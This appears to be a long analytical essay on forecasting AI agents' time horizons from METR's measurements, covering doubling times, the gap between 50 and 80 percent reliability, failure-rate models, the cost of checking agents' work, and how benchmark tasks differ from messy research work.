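The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in or near that range. For the strongest models, their method and METR's give nearly the same success curves. They also estimated each model's underlying ability directly, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, so METR's graph seems to be a good record of rising ability, even where the conversion into hours is poor.

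The conversion matters more for forecasts of month-long or year-long horizons, which rely on doublings beyond the longest task in version 1.1. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth models fit the version 1.1 data about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### From a doubling time to a date

If growth stays exponential, the date depends on three numbers: the current horizon, the required horizon and the doubling time. A required horizon k times as long as today's takes log2(k) doublings, so

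time needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

Going from a horizon of 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a 6.2-fold increase. That takes about 2.6 doublings (log2(6.2)), or 9.5 months at the fast rate. The table applies the same calculation to three horizons, counting from November 2026. The middle doubling time of 4.3 months is METR's earlier estimate of 131 days.

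| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months, early 2027 | 2 months, early 2027 | 4 months, early 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months, late 2027 | 11 months, late 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, late 2028 | 27 months, early 2029 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

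On these dates, a model would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. A forecast for 80 percent success has to start from the shorter 80 percent horizon.

The dates depend on the logarithm of the hours, so they are fairly insensitive to errors in the hours. If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves it by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. A tenfold disagreement about the required horizon amounts to 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one.

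Errors in the growth rate matter more the longer the required horizon is. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon by nine months and that of a one-year horizon by 21 months. Measuring the current horizon better therefore helps with nearby thresholds, but most of the uncertainty about distant ones comes from the growth rate.

Even the slower, seven-month doubling time now gives earlier dates than METR's original extrapolation. In January 2026, Kwa still endorsed the paper's projection that the long-run trend would reach 167 hours in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the same doubling time reaches 167 hours in mid-2028, because recent models are well above the old trend line.

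### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Horizons have grown partly because companies train models with more and more computing power, and companies cannot increase their spending this fast forever. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of horizon growth and more compute for the rest. Suppose this split still holds and algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If compute stopped growing, horizons would grow at 46 percent of their current rate, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.8. If compute growth only halved, the doubling time would rise to 4.9 months.

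The paper's range for the algorithmic share is 31 to 71 percent, which implies that horizons would double every 5 to 12 months if compute growth stopped. That may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

But a slowdown in compute growth could come too late to matter for some thresholds. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) expected compute growth to start slowing in about four years, around 2029. Models would reach a one-year horizon before then at the November rate, but not at the seven-month rate, so the slowdown would push the later forecasts back further.

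Reinforcement learning may run into limits sooner. While it uses only 1 percent of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by just 9 percent, but once it uses half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Greenblatt also thought returns might diminish when developers keep applying reinforcement learning to the same underlying model. In August 2025 he suspected the recent acceleration was a one-time jump with the release of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

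METR's fitted doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, so there is no sign yet of a return to the slower rate. This is good evidence against a sharp slowdown in 2025 or early 2026, but weaker evidence about the last few months, because a trend fitted to several years of models is slow to show a change. The measurements are also often uncertain by a factor of two, so a slowdown has to last for a while before it can be detected.

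One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that horizons could double every two months once models were learning eight-month tasks, because a single attempt might take more than two months. This overstates the difficulty, since agents usually work several times faster than people. An agent five times as fast would need about seven weeks for an eight-month task. Attempts that long would still slow training that relies on many of them, unless skills learned on shorter tasks carry over.

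### Reasons to expect growth faster than exponential

In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest argument for it is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve doesn't reach infinity in finite time, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doubling time has to shrink at some point before then.

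The argument does not give a date for that point. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a definite date. Moss's result is a reason not to read too much into such fits. Kwa thinks the argument for an eventual speed-up is good, but says there is little data on how strong the speed-up will be. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the setting that controls the speed-up can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

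A more concrete reason is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra points out that two people can hardly share the task of fixing one failing test, while a team can split up a month of software development. If most projects that take years consist largely of shorter pieces, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers and keeping detailed records for the others.

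Cotra herself doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding how the whole fits together, and she guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. An agent with an 80-hour horizon could do the parts but fail at the planning. Greenblatt likewise expects the largest effect only after models complete one-month tasks 80 percent of the time. He thinks people who can do tasks that take several months already have the skills for tasks that take several years, but that being able to do a week-long task is not enough to do one that takes several months.

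The last argument is that AI now speeds up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces still better models, the doubling time should keep falling. This persuaded Lifland and colleagues to forecast earlier dates.

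The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that it happened. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. A forecast could also count the effect twice, because a doubling time measured in November 2026 already includes some of the help AI gave developers of recent models. The next doublings would be faster only if AI gave enough additional help to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

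The further away the threshold is, the more the shape of the curve changes the date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 if the doubling time stayed constant, and a one-year horizon in 17 months, compared with 22. After 36 months the horizon would be infinite. If each doubling took 10 percent more time instead, the one-month horizon would take 10.3 months and the one-year horizon 29. The dispute about the shape of the curve therefore matters little to someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough, but it shifts the date by about 12 months for someone who requires a one-year horizon.

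## How much reliability a replacement researcher needs

A forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon in late 2027 is based on a 50 percent success rate on such tasks. Requiring 80 percent delays the date by seven to 12 months at the current pace, since 80 percent horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than 50 percent ones. The reliability the job requires depends mostly on how much harm a failure does. A researcher can discard a broken script within minutes, but a wrong result that nobody notices can mislead a team for weeks.

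### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

For five models released between August 2025 and February 2026, METR got these pairs of horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 h | about 1 h | about 14 |
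| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

The first two rows come from version 1.0 of the task suite and the rest from version 1.1. All the figures are uncertain. For example, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50 percent horizon between 75 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon between 9 and 80 minutes.

On a logistic curve, 80 percent success means odds of four to one, so the gap depends only on how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer:

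50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

Here β is the slope in METR's natural-logarithm version of the curve. A slope of 1 puts the 80 percent horizon at a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The ratio between the two horizons implies a slope of about 0.83 for GPT-5 and about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6's curve is flatter, its success rate changes more slowly as tasks get longer or shorter.

At face value, the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is widening. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, released six months apart, the 50 percent horizon grew fivefold and the 80 percent horizon less than threefold. If that continued, models would progress much faster at completing harder tasks some of the time than at completing easier ones dependably, and a forecast based on 50 percent horizons would predict automation too early for any job that needs consistency.

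But much of the widening probably comes from the curve fitting, since a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the slope. Random error in the recorded task lengths also widens the gap for the strongest models, by lengthening the 50 percent horizon and shortening the 80 percent one. Barry's rough adjustment for that error, published by METR, puts Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six.

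Barry also tried giving all models the same slope, which makes the ratio about five for each. This version can't show a widening gap, but it predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. So these data contain little evidence that newer models are less consistent, relative to their 50 percent horizons, than older ones.

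"80 percent success" is also ambiguous. Moss distinguishes an 80 percent chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR computes, from an 80 percent chance on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. Moss estimates that the choice changes the 80 percent horizon by about a factor of ten. The random task is the better model of a job, because a junior researcher can't choose to work only on tasks of average difficulty.

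### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one parameter instead of two. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. If it gets through h minutes half the time, it gets through 2h minutes a quarter of the time, and in general

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

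The 50 percent horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. To find the horizon for another success rate p, set 0.5^(t/h) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

This gives a horizon of about 0.32h at 80 percent reliability, 0.15h at 90 percent, and 0.014h at 99 percent. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten.

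Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of steps that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that completes one day's work half the time would then complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why horizons grow exponentially. An agent that makes a fatal error in 1 percent of steps has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon at any success rate. This fits the early data well, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50 percent horizon every 212.

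A constant failure rate fits the size of the gap less well, since it implies that the 50 percent horizon is 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error, but ratios of five to ten are harder to explain that way. Human results don't fit a constant failure rate either. People's success rate was about 50 percent at an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20 percent.

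In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes over the course of a task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 50 percent horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, which is close to the ratio in METR's recent figures.

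METR's logistic curve fits slightly better still, so the data don't settle which one to use. The choice hardly matters near 50 percent but matters enormously at high success rates. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the formulas imply:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 2 h 18 min | 52 min | 3 min |
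| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 s |
| Logistic, slope fitted to Opus 4.6 | 1 h 10 min | 18 min | 19 s |

If horizons double every 3.6 months and each curve keeps its shape, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length 22 months after the 50 percent horizon on the constant-rate curve, and 40 months after it on the curve fitted to Opus 4.6. Ord thinks much useful work requires 99 percent reliability, and he concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

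### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall as it works just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Overall success is then 73 percent on one-hour tasks and 36 percent on eight-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the one-hour tasks at a constant rate would expect only 8 percent on the eight-hour tasks, and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more careful as it works. A failure rate that really did fall during a task would be good news for long research projects, because an agent that got through the first day would be likely to get through the second.

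Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies to METR's graph, because any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising failure rate. Measuring the curve more precisely cannot rule this out.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row on a task is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. For the strongest models in METR's data, it was typically only as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. It could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. The evidence is fragile, because in version 1.1 of the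 task suite no strong model shows a clear effect once Zhao leaves out tasks with estimated lengths. None of the main analyses shows signs of a falling failure rate, though this is partly because the intervals are wide.

The same repeated runs show that failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who required four successes in four runs and found horizons about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success. If runs were independent, a 50 percent chance of four straight successes would require an 84 percent chance of success on each run, and the horizon would shrink by more than it does when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. A manager who learns which assignments an agent handles well can therefore get much better reliability than the agent's average suggests, but only by giving the other assignments to people.

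### Why METR does not report a 99 percent horizon

According to METR, measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent.

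When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks among the 170. Leaving them out raised the 50 percent horizon by 28 percent, to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase well within the margin of error. But if the same share of short tasks, 4 percent, were faulty, a perfect agent would score only 96 percent on them and would have no 99 percent horizon.

People don't easily reach 99 percent reliability either. Barry's note for METR mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100. No junior researcher, therefore, meets a 99 percent requirement on day-long research tasks, but junior researchers can notice most of their failures before anyone relies on the results.

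### What a failure costs

Consider a task that takes a researcher eight hours. Each attempt by an agent costs the equivalent of one researcher hour, which covers the instructions, the computing bill and a check of the result. If the check finds a fault, the agent tries again. If a wrong result gets through, it costs 80 hours, because two weeks of follow-up work build on it. Let p be the agent's success rate and m the share of failures that the check misses. Someone accepts an attempt with probability p + m(1 − p), so

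expected cost = (cost of an attempt + 80 × m(1 − p)) / (p + m(1 − p))

The table gives the cost in researcher hours. In the last row, each attempt also needs an experiment that costs as much as 40 hours of a researcher's pay, while the person needs that experiment only once.

| Situation | Agent at 50% | Agent at 80% | Agent at 99% | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check finds every failure | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 8 |
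| Check misses a tenth of failures | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Check misses half of failures | 28 | 10 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Check finds every failure, but each attempt needs a costly experiment | 82 | 51 | 41 | 48 |

When checking is quick and catches every failure, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts already takes a quarter of the time the person would need, and raising its success rate to 80 percent saves only another 45 minutes. Even 80 percent is too low when the check misses half of all failures or when every failed attempt wastes an expensive experiment.

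The example assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too generous. Suppose instead that, as with GPT-5 near its horizon, the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Suppose also that the check is perfect and a person takes over after two failures. The average task then takes 4.8 hours instead of 2.0. Allowing a third attempt raises the average slightly, because the agent will never solve most of the remaining tasks. The person still does about four tasks in ten, which is far from full automation.

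Retrying works better when the agent can see what went wrong. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes agents that first write a set of tests and then keep improving a program until it passes them. Bad decisions matter less because later tests expose them. For software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, the post estimated that the 50 percent horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years. It predicted that the 90 percent horizon at the end of that year would be more like hours or days.

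AI research contains tasks from every row of the table. Redwood Research considers building simple internal tools and implementing an experiment from a precise specification easy to check. Optimizing a full-scale training run belongs in the bottom row, because only expensive experiments show whether the change is correct and efficient. Errors in building the environments where models practice tasks can go unnoticed, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound. Redwood Research thinks that most research at AI companies needs either expensive verification or a lot of judgment. A 50 percent horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to the coding part of a junior researcher's job but a poor guide to most of the rest.

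### Does a tenfold speed-up need near-full automation?

METR's argument about review time supports the same conclusion. If reviewing code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, a tenfold speed-up requires engineering to run almost without people. METR used this argument to explain why it did not expect models with horizons below 20 hours to speed up researchers tenfold.

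Failures lower the maximum speedup further. Suppose that review takes 5 percent of the time needed to write the code, and that people redo whatever the agent gets wrong. At 80 percent reliability, they spend 5 percent of the original time on review and 20 percent on repairs, so they are at most four times as fast. For them to be ten times as fast, the agent has to succeed on 95 percent of tasks. If review takes 10 percent of the original time, the agent has to succeed on every task for them to reach that speed.

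The premise about review is weaker than the arithmetic. Redwood Research reports two large software projects in which agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after one to two hours of written guidance. Even two hours is less than half a percent of three working months. The agents needed occasional reminders to keep going and clean up their code, and the results had bugs, missing features and low code quality. The example shows that people can skip detailed review on some projects, but a company might not accept such flaws in the code it trains its models with.

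A second AI could do the review instead. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, 2.4 percent of accepted work would be wrong if the reviewer missed a tenth of the failures, and 11 percent if it missed half. The reviewer's average accuracy matters less than whether it overlooks the same things as the agent that wrote the code. Repeated runs of one model mostly fail on the same tasks, so a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the agent's mistakes. Redwood Research suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests, which helps when tests can measure the quality of the work. It also found that agents were prone to approving poor work when the task called for taste or judgment.

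Kwa points out that even with automated review, work other than coding can cap the speed-up. If that work is a strict bottleneck and takes up half of researchers' time, the speed-up is at most twofold.

AI could still accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. At 80 percent reliability, if reviewing the AI's work takes 5 percent of the time needed to do it by hand, engineers are up to four times as fast as they would be without AI.

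Replacing a junior researcher requires less reliability than achieving a tenfold speed-up, because junior researchers also make mistakes and their seniors already spend time finding them. If a person lets a serious error through in 5 percent of tasks, the eight-hour task in the example takes 12 hours on average, including the time lost to those errors. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks would then take fewer hours on average, even with a check that misses half its failures.

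*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, goes further and argues for comparing AI's success rate at each task length with people's instead of with a fixed percentage. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so a fixed percentage probably understates how quickly AI is approaching human performance.

It is hard to find the right people to compare a model with. According to METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds on more than three quarters of 90-minute tasks, while METR's contractors succeeded on about half. Yet Anthropic's staff did not think it could replace an entry-level researcher. Employees can't drop a hard task as easily as the contractors could, so a comparison with junior researchers working on their own projects would set a higher standard.

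Once an agent meets that standard, review time limits how much it can speed up research more than it limits whether it can replace a junior researcher. If a senior researcher spends an hour checking each day of a junior's work, an agent whose work takes the same time to check can take over the job. But an agent that produces five days of junior work every day needs five hours of checking a day, which leaves the senior researcher little time for anything else.

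## How far benchmark tasks differ from everyday research

An agent's work takes longest to check when nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like. This situation is common in research but rare in METR's task suite, where a program scores every task. METR calls the features of real work that benchmark tasks mostly lack "messiness", and it has tried to measure how much they lower agents' success rates. Anyone who compares a benchmark horizon with a research job has to decide how much to shorten the horizon to account for these features.

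### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues (2025) listed 16 factors that they expected to make real tasks harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it is a whole real-world task that nobody has simplified |
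| Limited resource | success depends on something the agent can't replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weak worker could well do permanent damage in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | conditions change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions had an effect |
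| Human scoring | a program can't produce the whole score |
| Unstated purpose | the result has to be useful in ways the instructions leave out |
| Unclear scoring rules | the agent has to guess how to weigh one aim against another |
| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit its weaknesses |
| No ready-made check | the task provides no way to test an answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others or manage several processes at once |
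| Self-modification | the agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it could not know beforehand |
| Novelty | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Smaller research assignments can be messy too. Suppose a colleague asks a junior researcher why a model got worse at arithmetic after its training data changed. This assignment has seven messiness factors: the problem is real, several changes could have caused it, the researcher has to search unfamiliar logs, the compute budget for experiments is limited, no program can score the answer, there is no ready-made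 check, and the colleague hasn't explained what the answer is for.

Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1 percent, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. If the 8.1 means percentage points, then for an agent with a 50 percent chance of success and the slope of 0.7 from the earlier worked example, one more point of messiness has the same effect as making the task 1.4 times as long. If the odds kept falling at that rate, the horizon for research papers would be 6 to 46 times shorter than for an average task in the suite. That range is too wide to use as a discount, and it relies on messiness scores higher than any task in the suite received.

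### A fixed discount or slower growth

Success rates followed similar trends on the cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found neither a plateau nor clearly slower progress on the messier tasks.

At face value, this supports treating the horizon for messy work as a constant fraction of the measured one. Such a fixed discount, like an error in the current horizon, would move forecast dates much less than a slower doubling time would.

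But the evidence covers only tasks with scores up to 8, and the researchers chose the factors partly because agents at the time struggled with them. They warn that this choice may exaggerate the effect, and that score-based adjustments may work less well for much later models.

Messiness can even make a task easier for an agent. In a task that required finding a fact in a folder of research papers, Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names and made the instructions vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, missed the file because it was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer instructions left out the name, and o1 searched more widely.

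A later analysis of METR's transcripts, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, tested several explanations for why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mainly to the limits of the data and method, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of tasks can explain the pattern.

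Some evidence suggests that progress also differs between kinds of work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, although the data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

Estimates differ on how much shorter time horizons are for ordinary work inside AI companies than for benchmark tasks. In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that horizons on METR's suite were two or three times as long as on randomly chosen internal tasks, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. In November, Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argued that the gap was growing.

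Part of the difference is that Naam compared horizons at 80 percent success, which can be far below those at 50 percent when tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Naam also estimated the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks. Still, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 months at the November rate, while a two- to threefold gap takes four to six months.

A fixed discount on the time horizon is a reasonable first guess for technical tasks slightly messier than METR's, but work that depends on judgment may also need a longer doubling time.

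### Human reviewers and people who know the project

A program that passes its tests can still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain. In follow-up work to the 2025 paper, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

In a small experiment in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues gave three models the issues from METR's own code repository that maintainers and contractors had also worked on. The maintainers scored each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only small flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The strongest model, o1, averaged above 0.8 on two issues and zero on the other four.

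One of the tasks on which models scored zero was adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed about five minutes and a contractor needed 93 minutes, but the models failed in all of their roughly 30 runs. The models knew the project's tools, which the contractors often didn't, but struggled with the larger context of the code.

If contractors also took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on long tasks, work that takes an outsider 27 hours would take someone who knows the project only 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The ratio probably shrinks on longer tasks, though, because much of an outsider's extra time goes into learning how the project works. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on issues that took maintainers five minutes, but between five and six times as long on one that took maintainers 20 minutes. These figures come from only a handful of attempts, and the contractor's solution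 to the longer issue still needed changes.

The measured doubling time can also change depending on whose completion times are used. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. When METR timed contractors on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, they took between 8 and 84 minutes. On two fixes estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, which is within the estimated range.

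The ratings were too low mainly for easy fixes, so they made the weaker models' horizons look too short. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

### Other kinds of computer work

Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At the November doubling time, that gap amounts to a delay of 19 to 24 months. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

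This gap probably matters less for an AI researcher than for an office worker whose programs have only a graphical interface. Agents can start training runs, read logs and draw graphs by writing code. Research staff also use dashboards and video calls, but a company automating their work could give agents the same information as text.

### Trials with developers

Time horizons measure what agents can do alone, while most researchers use agents as assistants. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced developers worked with and without AI tools on projects they knew well. The tools slowed the developers down by 19 percent, according to the summary in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

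At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, measured by how long tasks take an outsider. By the ratio from METR's repository, a maintainer would do the same work in three to ten minutes. An agent that gets it right half the time saves the maintainer very little after they have written the instructions, waited and checked the result. This may explain part of the slowdown.

The trial provides little evidence about current agents, which have horizons more than 30 times as long. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* links to an update on its study of developers and to an exploratory attempt to use transcripts of coding agents to estimate time savings.

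In November 2026, METR tried a different design in the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. It randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

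The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. Its goal can also be measured automatically, much like the goal of one RE-Bench task. The pilot is good evidence that newer models help more with this sort of engineering, but a researcher who has to decide whether a program is worth speeding up might gain less.

### Software that agents can check themselves

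Benchmarks understate AI time horizons on some kinds of work. As of March 2026, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of a month to several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He thinks this is about 20 times the horizon on METR's task suite, and considers a ratio well over 100 plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about four.

Companies can train models on easily verified tasks, but Greenblatt thinks it matters more that agents can test and fix their own work as they go. Longer projects then aren't necessarily more likely to fail.

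His evidence consists of demonstrations, including his own large projects and a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites a similar result from Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit, which Epoch AI judged would take a person weeks. Nobody has timed skilled people on a large sample of such projects, so the estimate is much less precise than METR's. It also assumes that the agent's computing and experiments may cost as much as a person doing the same work.

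The best models of early 2026 therefore had very different horizons depending on the work:

| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Easily verified software that needs few new ideas | A month to several years | Greenblatt's estimate from demonstrations |
| METR's version 1.1 tasks | 12 hours | Measurement of Opus 4.6 |
| Randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | Greenblatt's gap of two to three times, applied to Opus 4.6 |
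| Operating a computer from the screen | 7 to 18 minutes | METR's older ratio, if it still held |

Agents can have short time horizons even on tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt also had agents try to improve something in AI research that was already well optimized, where they could measure success. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

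Most AI research is not the easy kind. Much of it requires judgment, which Greenblatt believes is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. One possible reason is that judgment comes mainly from pretraining, the long first phase of training, where he guesses progress is two to three times slower than overall AI progress.

### Judgment and open-ended research

METR's November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

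Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A model can evidently clear that bar without producing something METR would use. The ratings also aren't in units of time, so they can't show whether the ability doubles every four months or every year. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

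AI models are also weak at choosing between research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Opus 4.6. They discussed their disagreements, and the final test kept only pairs of proposals they felt confident about. Fable 5 chose the proposal they preferred in 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

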